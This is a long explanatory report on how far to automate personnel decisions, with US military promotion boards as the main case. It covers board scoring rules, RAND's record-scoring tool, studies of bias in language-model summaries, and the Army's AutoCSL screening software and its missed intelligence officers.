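# Human Oversight or Full Automation in Personnel Decisions, with Military Promotion as the Main Case

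## How promotion decisions are made and which steps can be automated

Personnel decisions include hiring, assigning, promoting and dismissing people. Armed forces and other large employers now use software to read records, score people and sort candidates, but people disagree about how much of the process to automate. Some would limit software to summarising records, others would let it screen and recommend while people make the final decision, and others would let it decide some cases outright. Promotion in the United States military is a useful case because the services publish their procedures in great detail and an officer who is not promoted may lose their career.

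*How the U.S. Air Force Can Incorporate New Data Technologies* (Schulker, Walsh et al., 2022) traces statistical selection in the U.S. military to the 1960s and 1970s, when Defense Department research produced a test battery to predict which of hundreds of jobs would suit a recruit. Officer promotion decisions, however, are still made mostly by people.

### One officer's file

A US Air Force pilot with about 15 years' service might be a major hoping for promotion to lieutenant colonel. The service considers a major "in the zone", meaning on time, only after three years in the grade. According to the National Academies' *Force Development, Utilization, and Retention*, officers usually enter the zone for promotion to major at about 10 years' service, to lieutenant colonel at about 15 and to colonel at about 20. The pilot competes only against officers in the same competitive category, a group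 of related career fields, which in this case is air operations and special warfare.

A selection board first reviews service records and recommends whom to promote. Most of what follows comes from *Officer Promotions and Selective Continuation* (2024), the Department of the Air Force's rulebook. The Secretary of the Air Force appoints the members, who must outrank the candidates. A small board has five members, a medium one seven and a large one thirteen. A board president supervises but does not score.

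Preparation starts about 150 days before the board meets. Personnel staff send out a printout of the major's data, and the major must find any mistakes in it. A senior rater, a high-ranking superior, writes a promotion recommendation, which can range from "Definitely Promote" to "Do Not Promote". The major may add a letter of up to ten pages. The file that reaches the board also holds years of performance reports, a one-page career summary, and any adverse information, such as a reprimand or the findings of an investigation. It holds no photograph because the Department of Defense's *DoD Commissioned Officer Promotion Program Procedures* (2020) forbids showing one to the board.

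Board members first practise on trial records to bring their standards closer together. Each member then scores the major's file by secret ballot, without discussion, from 6 ("lowest in potential") to 10 ("absolutely superior") in half-point steps. A score of 7.5 means average. If two members' scores differ by 2 points or more (a "split"), the board may discuss the file, and only those members may change their scores.

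Suppose five members give the major 8.0, 8.5, 8.0, 7.5 and 8.5. There is no split, and the total is 40.5. Staff rank all the candidates by total score in an order of merit list, and the service fills places from the top down to a cut line. The Army also uses such a list to pick battalion commanders. Task & Purpose's *Making sense of the Army’s battalion command selection* describes members voting on hundreds of files to produce a "1 to X" ranking.

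The number of places is the promotion rate the Secretary has authorised multiplied by the number of officers in the zone. Officers whom an earlier board passed over compete for the same places but don't add to them. In the major's category, the 2025 board chose 485 of the 1,041 officers it considered, or 47%, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases latest field grade officer promotions*. The odds were worse at the higher rank of colonel, where the board chose 206 of 671 in the same category, or 31%, according to a second Air Force Personnel Center notice with the same title.

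Ties make the cut line hard to draw. Five members scoring in half points can produce only 41 different totals, so 1,041 files would average about 25 per total, with far more in the middle of the range. Suppose 470 files score 41.0 or better, 30 score 40.5 and 36 score 40.0. (These counts are invented, but the rules are real.) With 485 places, the first cut line falls below 41.0, because taking everyone at 40.5 would bring the total to 500. The 66 files at 40.5 and 40.0, including our major's, go into the "gray zone", and the board scores them again to fill the remaining fifteen places.

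Some of this procedure is already mechanical. Before the board settles the gray zone, its staff check the files against fixed lists. A high-scoring file that contains a reprimand goes back to the members for rescoring, and so does a low-scoring file that belongs to a former prisoner of war, an astronaut or an officer with a "Definitely Promote" recommendation. Members may confirm their original score. The president also looks through the files just below the gray zone and may add one that seems to have been scored inconsistently.

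If the Secretary has asked for a minimum number of officers with a particular skill, staff move such officers up the list to meet it, displacing those at the bottom. The board then certifies that its choices are both "fully qualified", meaning good enough for the higher grade, and "best qualified", meaning better than the other candidates. The board can therefore pass over a major who is fully qualified.

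The board only makes recommendations, which it reports to the Secretary of the Air Force. For grades from captain to colonel, the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness approves the report. Promotion to major and above also needs the Senate's consent. The Secretary of Defense may remove a name from a report at these grades, and the service may delay a promotion while it investigates an allegation. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recounts that members of Congress have questioned how Secretary Pete Hegseth has reportedly used such powers over generals and admirals. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* that candidates for the first general's star now also face a "Joint Warfighter Evaluation", which Hegseth announced in September 2026.

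The major learns the outcome but not the score, because the Air Force does not release board scores. Staff destroy the score sheets once the results are approved.

### "Up or out"

American military officers must win promotion within a set period or leave, a rule known as "up or out", whereas most civilian employees who miss a promotion keep their jobs. According to the National Academies, the Navy has used versions of this rule since 1916, and Congress extended it across the services in 1947. A later board reconsiders officers who are not promoted on time. Officers passed over a second time for the ranks of captain through lieutenant colonel generally have to leave about seven months after the results come out.

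There are exceptions. An officer who qualifies for retirement, or will within two years, may stay until then. The service may also keep officers through "selective continuation", for instance because they have a scarce skill. But US officers normally qualify for a pension at 20 years, and our major has served 15. Two failures in successive years could end the major's career before the protected period begins, unless the Air Force chose to continue it. The half-point between 40.5 and 41.0 can therefore matter a great deal to an officer in this position.

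The service also has a stake in these decisions because it fills its senior ranks almost entirely from its own junior ranks. If it fails to produce good lieutenant colonels, it cannot easily hire them from outside.

### What software could do with the file

The best-known scheme for describing degrees of automation comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For selecting a decision, the paper adapts a ten-level scale from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time,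 and at level 10 it acts without regard to human input.

Seven steps, in rising order of influence, fit promotion better. Here is what each would do to the major's file.

1. Retrieve. Software collects the reports, the recommendation and the letter, and flags anything missing. The members read and judge as before. A lost performance report could still hurt the major, which is why the Air Force has officers check their own records. Companies are already selling software for personnel administration: Salesforce, a business-software firm, said in August 2026 that the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*.

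2. Summarise. Software condenses fifteen years of reports into a page. The one-page career summary is a simple version of this, and the Department of Defense already lets boards consider "automated computer summaries" of the official record. A summary that goes beyond dates and job titles has to leave things out, though, and a member in a hurry may never see what it left out.

3. Score. Software rates the file, say at 8.1. Much depends on when the members see the number. If they see it before voting, five separate judgements all start from the same figure, and the secret ballot no longer keeps them independent. If they see it afterwards, it works more like the split rule, as a reason to look again.

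4. Recommend. Software marks the file "select" or "do not select", or proposes a whole list of 485 names. The members can accept the proposal or override it, that is, make a decision that departs from the system's output. The major's fate now depends partly on how readily they do so.

5. Screen out. Software removes the files it rates lowest, and the board reads the rest. This is where the Army's screening algorithm belongs. If the major's file survives, the board treats it as before, against a smaller field. If it does not, no member opens it.

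6. Decide unless a person objects. Software draws up the list, and the list takes effect after, say, ten days unless a board member steps in. Under a recommendation, nothing happens to the major until somebody acts. Here, the result stands if nobody does.

7. Decide alone. Software scores the files, draws the cut line and issues the result, and nobody judges the major's case. People still set the number of places, choose what the system measures and answer for the policy. Their judgement applies to the system as a whole.

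The first four steps are decision support, in which software gives its output to a person who makes the decision. Step 7 is fully automated, meaning the decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. Step 6 is also fully automated whenever the objector never looks at the file. A service can mix the steps, for example by using summaries for every file and automatic decisions only for the clearest ones.

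### Where support becomes decision

Step 5 is hard to classify as human or automated. Suppose software removes the lowest-rated 300 of the 1,041 files, and the board reads the other 741 and picks its 485. The software has made a fully automated decision about the 300 officers, because they were rejected without any person judging them. A spokesman could still truthfully say that people chose every officer on the promotion list.

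On the ten-level automation scale, narrowing the options to a few is level 3, below suggesting a single one. This order suits a pilot or plant operator choosing among actions, because an action isn't harmed by being discarded. In promotion the options are people, so this report ranks screening out above recommending. An officer who is screened out loses the chance to have a person read their file, which an officer with a bad recommendation still has.

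The Defense Department's rules already treat early removal from consideration as a separate decision. With the Secretary of Defense's permission, a service may narrow the pool of officers before certain boards consider it. But the service may remove an officer only if a separate screening board recommends it, and only after giving the officer written notice and a chance to comment.

Some officers are kept from a promotion board without any judgement of merit. A major with only two years in the grade is not yet considered, and nobody reads the file to see if the officer is exceptional. But the time-in-grade rule is public, and anyone can check it against the officer's date of rank. A screening score instead estimates how good the officer is, which is what the board meets to judge.

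The other steps can also shift from supporting a decision to making it. If members read only the summary, whatever wrote it has shaped the result. If they approve every recommendation, their signatures add little. Whether a system supports or makes the decision therefore depends on what people do with the file, not on the system's place in the official procedure.

### Two ways to be wrong

A system can make two kinds of mistake about the major. Wrongful exclusion means rejecting someone whom a sound full review would have selected, and wrongful selection means choosing someone whom such a review would have turned down. Boards made up entirely of people can also make both mistakes.

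If a sound review would fill all 485 places and the system also fills 485, every officer wrongly left out is matched by one wrongly selected. The two mistakes need not be equally serious. Suppose a screen drops the strongest officer in the category, and the board then chooses perfectly among the remaining files. The freed place goes to the officer who would have ranked 486th. That officer is probably almost as good as number 485, so leaving out the strongest officer is the more serious mistake.

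Mistaken promotions are easier to notice than mistaken rejections. An officer promoted by mistake serves as a lieutenant colonel, and superiors report on how well that officer does. An officer passed over by mistake may be gone within two years, and nobody learns how that officer would have done as a lieutenant colonel. A board that sees only the files that pass a screen can catch a weak file that got through, but not a strong one that was screened out.

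All this depends on the idea of a "sound full review", which is hard to define near the cut line, where a second scoring of the same 66 files might well produce a different fifteen names. The Air Force has a practical substitute for when an officer missed a board through an administrative error or went before it with a materially flawed record. After each board, staff keep a sample of files from both sides of the line, normally the five lowest-scoring selections and the eight highest-scoring rejections. A special selection board can later score the disputed file alongside files from that sample to see which side of the line it belongs on.

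## The view that machines should only summarise the record

Under the most cautious position on automation, software would only summarise each officer's file, and the board would do everything else. Members would still open every file, score it and be accountable for the score. The software would never rate an officer or drop one from consideration.

### Why stop at summaries

Board members are short of time. According to the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Promotion Board Process*, each member of one board took a random block of candidates and had about twenty minutes per candidate to review the file, make notes and decide on a recommendation to the full board. At that pace, one reader would need about 347 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, to review the 1,041 files in the major's category.

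They seem to lack time more than information. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, interviewed 19 promotion board members, who said that evaluation reports gave them enough to inform their decisions. A tool that helps people absorb those reports would therefore address the shortage of time, and in principle it could do so without judging anyone. The fair comparison is with the notes a busy officer makes in twenty minutes, not a perfect reading of the file, since members of that Marine Corps board relied on a colleague's briefing for candidates outside their own block.

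Summaries could also bring written reports into decisions where nobody reads them now. Schulker and colleagues reported in 2022 that the Air Force reads records by hand only for a few purposes, such as professional education, command and promotion, because doing so takes so much labour. It relies on rough categories, such as whether someone has held a staff job, for officers' other career moves.

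Mistakes are also easier to correct. If a summary omits the major's best report, any of the five members may still find it in the file. The omission leads to a wrongful exclusion only if the members also fail to look. When software screens out a file, the members don't see it and so can't catch the mistake.

*Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) advised the Air Force to give priority to systems that automatically summarise narrative records. The study came from RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of the Air Force's personnel research. It reviewed the research and Air Force personnel policy, and it built and tested systems that gave recommendations to education and promotion boards. Its reasoning was partly about risk. Even organisations that use machine learning widely seldom use it in personnel work, and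 the study advised the Air Force to control both how much is at stake in a decision and how much influence the software has over it. An earlier RAND study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021), found that concerns about privacy, fairness and explanation were greatest where a system would make decisions that alter officers' careers.

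RAND's 2024 advice, however, allows software to do more than summarise eventually. It recommends starting with limited cases, testing that the systems are accurate, fair and explainable, and then gradually raising either the software's influence or the stakes. A RAND report on the Defense Department's civilian workforce also lists automated résumé screening as a promising use. Anyone who wants to limit software to summaries permanently needs a further argument, usually that a candidate is owed a human judgement or that people will defer to anything stronger than a summary.

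Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, takes the stricter view. It uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, but says in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) that its tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". An asylum officer's task is close to a promotion board member's, except that the officer does not rank candidates. Both read a long personal record and make a decision that may change someone's life.

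### How RAND's system picks out the important lines

RAND's own tool for summarising personnel records is the Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS). Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, built it from officer performance reports and the results of past boards, including those that chose lieutenant colonels and colonels. It works in four steps.

1. Split the text. Software breaks each report into terms, which can be single words or short phrases.

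2. Index the records. Each officer's record becomes a long row of ones and zeros, with a one for every term it contains and a zero for every term it lacks. Word order mostly disappears, which is why programmers call this a "bag of words".

3. Fit a model to past decisions. The software gives every term a weight and adjusts the weights until the totals separate the officers whom past boards promoted from those they passed over as well as possible. Terms common among promoted officers tend to get positive weights.

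4. Write the summary. The software looks up the weights of the terms in a new file and shows the reader the most significant statements and the main "detractors", meaning the lines that count against the officer.

The arithmetic in step 3 is simple addition:

total = starting value + (weight 1 × term 1) + (weight 2 × term 2) + ...

Each term is 1 if the file contains it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the starting value is −0.3, a total above zero predicts promotion, and our major's reports contain three phrases that the model knows. (The phrases and weights are invented.)

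| Phrase in the major's reports | Weight | Place in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| "Joint Staff next" | +1.4 | Most significant statement |
| "dependable officer" | −0.9 | Main detractor |
| "ran base blood drive" | +0.1 | Left out |

The total is −0.3 + 1.4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = +0.3, so the model predicts that a board would promote the major. If raters save warmer words for their best people, past boards will have passed over many of the officers described as a "dependable officer", even though the phrase sounds like praise. An experienced colonel would know this, and the model can learn it from past boards' decisions.

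A linear model like this one can't detect that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, handles context and paraphrase much better, yet Schulker, Williams and colleagues found that it predicted board results only about as well as the simple models did. The reason is how officers write. In Federal News Network's *Air Force finds algorithm can help predict an officer’s future performance*, David Schulker described reports made of cryptic one-line bullets, full of acronyms, in a code that each generation teaches the next. Raters reserve certain phrases for top performers. The "push" statement, which recommends an officer's next job, is an important signal, and the word "joint" appeared in many of the terms that the model associated with success. If raters communicate through stock phrases, a program can capture most of their meaning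 by checking for those phrases.

Another advantage of the simple model is that anyone can read its weights. But the result depends on the raters' coded language. A bag-of-words model probably wouldn't do as well at a company whose managers write freely about their staff, and the Air Force would have to refit the model whenever its raters changed how they write.

In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, published by RAND in October 2025, Hyde, Lim and colleagues extended the tool to senior enlisted personnel and added administrative data from the Air Force's personnel database. Either the reports or the database alone could predict careers, but the best models used both, and they recommended that the service adopt the combined version, called Model 3. They found that some features of a record mattered throughout a career, while others gained or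 lost importance with seniority. They also reported higher accuracy than before, on stricter measures. Accuracy here means success in predicting outcomes such as promotion, so it measures how well the tool reproduces the Air Force's past choices, not how well it identifies people who would make good commanders.

Hyde and colleagues describe the tool as a way to identify promising candidates and as a benchmark to compare with the decisions of raters and development teams. Both uses go well beyond summarising text.

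### The recommendation inside the summary

PReSS can move so easily from summarising to scoring because it uses the same weights for both. In the worked example, a board member who never sees the +0.3 still sees one strong point in the major's favour and one weaker point against, and can guess the total without much difficulty. Removing the number makes the recommendation less precise but does not eliminate it.

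The weights also determine what the summary leaves out. If the major was the first in the Air Force to train a squadron to print its own drone parts, no past file contains the phrase, so the model has no weight for it and omits it. A member reading the full report might think it the best line in fifteen years. Such a summary is least reliable about officers who have done something new, and those may be the officers a service wants at a time of technical change.

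A similar problem arises if past boards undervalued some kind of work, such as instructing. Instructing then doesn't predict promotion in the training data, so the model gives it little weight, the summaries omit it, and boards that rely on the summaries undervalue it again. When analysts refit the model on the new results, the low weight looks better supported. Raters may adapt as well. MyBaseGuide, a website for military families, already advises airmen to write their performance statements with keyword-reading software in mind.

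Schulker suggested in the same interview that software might alert a board that it had overlooked a good record and should look again. This could be very useful to the officer concerned, but it is a recommendation, so people who want software only to summarise records would have to reject it.

One way round the problem is to build summaries from a fixed list, such as every job, every award and each rater's closing line, so that everybody can see the rule and argue about it. Even fixed summaries cause disputes, though. Marine Corps boards see "relative values", numbers that compare the marks in a report with others by the same rater. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy and Marine Corps, published a paper on the problems these numbers cause and how to fix them (CNA, 2024).

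The direct evidence on how far summaries sway people comes mostly from shopping. In an experiment at the University of California San Diego, 70 people read either original product reviews or language-model summaries of them. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, against 52% for those who read the originals. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had looked for examples of extreme reframing, such as negative reviews that came out positive. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted summary can change a choice, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary one.

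A second shopping study is more troubling for the view, because the participants distrusted the software. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people ranked AI summaries below other users' reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries had more influence than the reviews about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. If board members behave the same way, a warning at the top of the page won't help much, because they are already sceptical.

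Promotion boards should have some advantages over shoppers, because their members know the language, take their official duty seriously and confer when their scores differ. Still, the finding weakens one of the Home Office's reassurances. None of the caseworkers its evaluators interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but the shoppers underestimated the influence too.

### Errors and slants in machine-written summaries

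PReSS selects lines that a rater wrote. A large language model writes new sentences, which are easier to read but can also be wrong.

The closest thing to a field test is the Home Office pilot, in which technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. If summaries for a promotion board failed at the same rate, about 94 of the 1,041 officers in the major's category would have a defective one. For the summaries that passed, reviewers found no sign that the tool had made decisions better or worse, using a sample from 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. That is mildly encouraging, but it applies to a process in which a specialist checks the output first. Only 42% of the caseworkers surveyed said the summary gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it, though just 26 people answered.

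The average error rate also does not show whose summaries contain the errors. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that nobody knows how the flawed summaries were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. Officers with unusual careers have a similar reason to worry, because errors may be more common in summaries of their records.

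A summary can keep every fact intact and still change the tone. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They classed each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The class changed in about 22% of cases, and with product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. About 6% of the summaries also reflected the opening third of the text noticeably more than the middle. If a major's personnel file were in date order, a summary with this bias would give too much weight to what the major did as a lieutenant.

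Bias by sex or race is harder to spot, because a reader sees only one version of each summary. To test for it, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a copy of each with the sex changed. Google's Gemma wrote more directly about men's health problems and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3, released in the same year as Gemma, showed no difference between the sexes on any measure. Finding no bias in one model therefore doesn't mean that another is free of it.

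Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, ran the nearest equivalent experiment for hiring. They made 1,073 artificial résumés, put eight names on each to suggest different races and sexes, and had four models produce nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for a job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the assessments occasionally did. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, the assessment mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management" under another, as if the applicant had already done it. The summaries almost never included the name, so a recruiter reading one would have no clue to what had caused the difference.

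The researchers then had two language models score the applicants out of ten. The table gives the share of cases in which the same applicant's scores differed by at least two points depending on the name.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Assessment sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full four-sentence summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The facts in the full summary evidently made the scores more consistent. But among the tenth of cases where the assessment wording varied most, 15.2% had gaps of two points or more with the full summary, against 7.2% with the résumé. When the models read the résumés directly, they consistently scored some racial groups higher. The summaries had an advantage here, because reading only the assessment sentence largely removed that pattern. The remaining differences were closer to random, so an audit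 comparing group averages would miss them. Since language models did the scoring, the study doesn't show whether human recruiters would react the same way.

Machine summaries may handle personal material worst. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of language-model summaries of people's life stories, reports that models underemphasised emotionally weighty events. The summaries also identified self-awareness as a value much less often for Black men. In a promotion file, similar material appears in the letter to the board, where an officer might explain a bad year after a death in the family.

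Many of these experiments used small models or models from 2024 and earlier, so their error rates may not hold for the best current systems. But the life-story study found that larger models sometimes introduced more bias, so using a larger model isn't a safe remedy by itself. An armed service would have to test the model it planned to use by running it on the service's own records with names and sexes swapped.

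### Keeping the full file in view

Supporters of summaries have good answers to some of these problems, the easiest being to link each statement to the passage it came from. The Home Office left such references out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. Links help a reader catch invented or distorted statements but not omissions, because a missing statement has no link to check.

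To deal with omissions, the software has to show what it left out. This would be easy with PReSS because it works from existing lines. The Air Force could display the whole report and highlight the heavily weighted lines, so the blood drive and the drone parts would stay on the page. Highlighting would still draw members' attention to some lines, but they could read the others without opening another document. With a language model, the display could list the reports that the summary didn't use.

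Other fixes change how the software writes. Nghiem and colleagues suggest separating the extraction of facts from the assessment, so a board could accept a list of jobs and results but leave out any sentence on the major's fitness for command. They also found that most of the cases that changed with the name also changed when the model ran again with the same name. A service could summarise each file twice and send it for closer reading if the two summaries differ, which would catch roughly three-quarters of the risky cases without recording anyone's race or sex. Alessa and colleagues had some success in reducing the tilt towards early material by splitting a text into thirds and giving each third an equal share of the summary.

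The order of reading matters for summaries as it does for scores. Reading the summary before the file may save members time, but it also influences how they read the file. Members can form their own first impression by scoring the file before they read the summary, but then they save no time.

The final issue is access to the full record. The Marine Corps board had every report available alongside its brief sheet, but twenty minutes left little time to read them. The Home Office goes further and requires caseworkers to read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirmed this requirement and said that the summary tool had gone into regular operation that April. Quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document. Norris did not mention specialists checking each summary first, as they had in the pilot.

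If board members must read the record themselves, the summary has a modest role. Caseworkers in the pilot said it reminded them what the claim was about, and a board member returning to the major's file for a second scoring could use it in the same way. This is the strongest version of the view because the members still read every report.

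## The view that machines may screen and recommend while people decide

Requiring board members to read every report protects an officer with an unusual career, but it also makes the members read the files of people with almost no chance. Supporters of screening consider this a waste of senior officers' time. They would let software score the files and remove the weakest, so the board could concentrate on the close cases. People would still choose everyone who won a promotion or a command.

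Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, head of the US Army's Human Resources Command, made this complaint about boards for enlisted soldiers in October 2025. The boards must score thousands of records, including those of soldiers "not even competitive for promotion", Rampy said in Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. Tom Malejko, the Army data scientist who built its screening software, called the alternative a "multiple hurdle" strategy in DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*. The first hurdle takes few resources and removes people who are unlikely to get through the later ones, so fewer people reach the hurdles that take more.

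Software that takes over the Army's first screening of files replaces a review that was never very thorough. Pilgrim (2023), in *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*, reports that members of the old command boards spent about two minutes or less on each file. At that pace, a member would get through the 1,041 files in the major's category in about 35 hours, a tenth of the time needed at the Marine Corps board's pace.

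In *Deep Neural Networks*, two Air Force officers, Newton and Masaitis, make a similar case for their service's special operations command. They describe a panel of about 15 senior officers who spend several days scoring hundreds of records to find future squadron commanders. The panel has only part of the last days to discuss who would suit which squadron, and it never gets to some of the candidates. Newton and Masaitis want software to produce the first ranking so that the panel can discuss the officers near the cut line. They oppose letting it make the final decision, because it is hard to see how a neural network reaches a score and the score may hide a bias.

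### How AutoCSL drew up the invitations

The Army tried this approach in its Command Assessment Program, which it started in 2019 to choose battalion and brigade commanders. Candidates went through five days of physical, written, verbal and psychological assessment. A board first had to read everyone's files and decide whom to invite. Al Eggerton, a senior personnel official, asked for a way to avoid running two boards, and Malejko built AutoCSL to replace the first one. (CSL stands for Centralized Selection List, the Army's list of officers chosen for command.)

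The Army planned to try the software alongside a traditional board before relying on it. According to Federal News Network's *Army pilots using AI to streamline selection boards*, the team trained an early version on about 140,000 evaluations and planned to use it to rank about 1,800 records. Kristin Saling, the officer who led the team, expected generals to spend three days checking the results instead of three weeks reading files.

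For the first live run, in 2023, the team trained AutoCSL on about 300,000 past evaluations. It used three items from each:

1. The senior rater's narrative, a few hundred characters of free text about the officer.
2. The senior rater's "block check", a choice of boxes. A senior rater may put no more than 49% of officers in the top box.
3. The rater's own block check, which has a similar limit.

The limits make the boxes informative. A senior rater with ten officers can put only four of them in the top box, however good the other six are.

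Malejko's team chose a random forest, a standard method for scoring or classifying records. It doesn't generate text, although DefenseScoop calls it a generative AI model. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree might start with whether the senior rater ticked the top box, go on to whether the narrative contains a certain phrase, and end in a score. The software builds each tree from a different random portion of the past evaluations, then combines the trees' results. In an invented example, three trees give an evaluation 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0, and the average is 4.5. The team found the random forest about as accurate as more complex models, and could see why an evaluation had received its score.

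AutoCSL scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the score a person had given. This agreement rate doesn't show that the human scores were right. It is also measured per evaluation, and boards generally look at five evaluations per candidate, according to a former officer quoted in Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders*. If gaps of more than half a point fell at random, about one officer in six would have at least one among the five. But the gaps probably cluster, because one officer's evaluations tend to describe similar work in similar words. If the software undervalues one of them, it may undervalue all five.

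The old process took six to eight weeks, including the board, checks by each branch (a professional field such as infantry or intelligence) and a general's approval. With the software, it took less than 18 hours. Malejko ran the program on a Thursday night, the branches checked the list on Friday morning, and the general had it by about two in the afternoon. According to an Army press release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, AutoCSL replaced eight boards and produced about as many invitations as in earlier years.

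Army leaders made just over a dozen substitutions, mostly to add promising officers whom they thought the software had overlooked. Staff also found one officer whose file the software should have considered but hadn't. The Army also let any candidate "walk on" to the assessment with the endorsement of a three-star general, and 18 did so. Col. Bob O'Brien, who ran the programme, told Pilgrim that this low number showed the invitation list was "pretty accurate". The number is weak evidence, because a good officer in a remote post might not have had a three-star general's support and so would not have been counted.

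Better evidence for the Army's view comes from cases where the software and the human scorers disagreed. Saling's team examined these and found that a reviewer had sometimes missed something or scored too harshly. In several cases, the team thought the software's score was fairer. Reviewers can easily make such mistakes when they spend two minutes on a file, and a second score gives staff a reason to look for them.

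The Army also moved its board to the end of the process, where a panel of senior leaders read the entire record of each officer who had passed the assessment and drew up the order of merit list. Human judgement arguably counted for more than before for these officers, but the panel never considered those whom AutoCSL had left out.

### The missing intelligence officers

One year, AutoCSL left out military intelligence officers who should have received invitations. Rampy blamed the wording of evaluations in certain branches, and people had to add more than 30 officers to the list.

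Malejko said in 2023 that the team did not train the software on an officer's branch. But an intelligence officer's evaluation describes different units and work from an infantry officer's, and raters in the two branches may praise people in different ways. Removing the branch label leaves these differences in the text. It may even make the problem worse, because the software then can't learn that a phrase means one thing in the infantry and another in intelligence.

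Press accounts of Rampy's remarks don't identify who noticed the mistake, but we can infer some likely answers from the invitation process. According to Army Human Resources Command's *MILPER Number* (2024), an official notice to officers, the Army sets the invitation list by comparing past performance with "the total requirements for each branch". A branch with too few candidates for its commands would stand out at once. Each branch also has career managers who check the list and know many of the officers who should be on it.

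Suppose military intelligence normally gets 60 invitations and one year gets 30. Anyone who compared the two lists would ask what had happened. Now suppose the software wrongly leaves out the same number of officers, but two from each of fifteen branches. Every branch's total looks normal, and a career manager would have to miss a particular person to notice anything. (These numbers are invented.)

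Many causes of error would produce the scattered pattern. Saling said that some officers had suffered because their superiors wrote bad evaluations. These officers may be in any branch, and no career manager looks after them as a group. Officers who have changed fields or spent years in an unusual job are in a similar position.

The people checking the list may also miss an error because they share it. Saling said that the files of women and minority officers scored lower than those of white men. Many of the white men served in prestigious branches such as armour and infantry, and the Army did not yet know how much of the gap came from branch. Software trained on past boards' scores would repeat any prejudice in them, and the resulting list would look normal to people used to the old lists.

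An officer's file can also be a poor guide to talent. Task & Purpose describes an officer who ranked last against 29 other candidates on the file-based list, then came first in the battalion assessment. Two generals who championed the assessment chose this example, so it is unlikely to be typical. Still, a screen based only on evaluations could have kept this officer out of the assessment.

Retraining seems to have helped. Rampy said that the number of officers wrongly left out had fallen from more than 30 to fewer than five a year, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. But that number includes only the mistakes that people found, so it would also fall if checkers came to trust the software and looked less closely. Experiments on human reviewers give reason to take that risk seriously.

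Reading a random sample of rejected files would help to show whether the software rejects officers wrongly. Suppose it rejects 1,000 officers, 30 of them wrongly. If a few board members read 100 of the rejected files, chosen at random and without seeing the scores, the sample would contain about three mistakes on average, with only about a 4% chance of containing none. At twenty minutes per file, reading the sample once would take about 33 hours. The method works for scattered errors as well as for a missing branch, although it can't correct a prejudice that the readers share.

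### How much margin a screen needs

The special operations test shows that a high agreement rate can hide a less reassuring one. Newton and Masaitis used the 2020 panel's scores for 332 officers from flying careers. Their neural network took 75 items from a personnel database, such as aircraft flown, schools attended and level of command, and predicted the panel's score on the usual scale from 6 to 10. They held back 83 records from training to test it. Officers were selected if they scored high enough for one of 160 places on the candidate list.

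| | Software selected | Software did not select |
|---|---|---|
| Panel selected | 38 | 5 |
| Panel did not select | 0 | 40 |

The software's choices matched the panel's for 78 of the 83 officers, or 94%. But it left out five of the 43 officers the panel had chosen, or nearly 12%. At that rate, it would leave out about 19 officers from a list of 160.

A screen can use a lower cut line than the panel, however. The lowest score that won a place was 8.23, and no prediction in the test was wrong by more than about 0.67. A screen that removed only officers with predicted scores below 7.56 would therefore have kept all 43. When Newton and Masaitis repeated the training about 100 times, the largest error in nearly every run was no more than 0.92. Allowing for an error that large would lower the line to 7.31.

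Each reduction makes wrongful exclusion less likely but gives the panel more files to read. If few officers score below 7.31, a screen this cautious will save little time. The supporters' case is therefore strongest where many candidates fall far below the line, as Rampy says they do on the enlisted boards, and weakest where most candidates are good.

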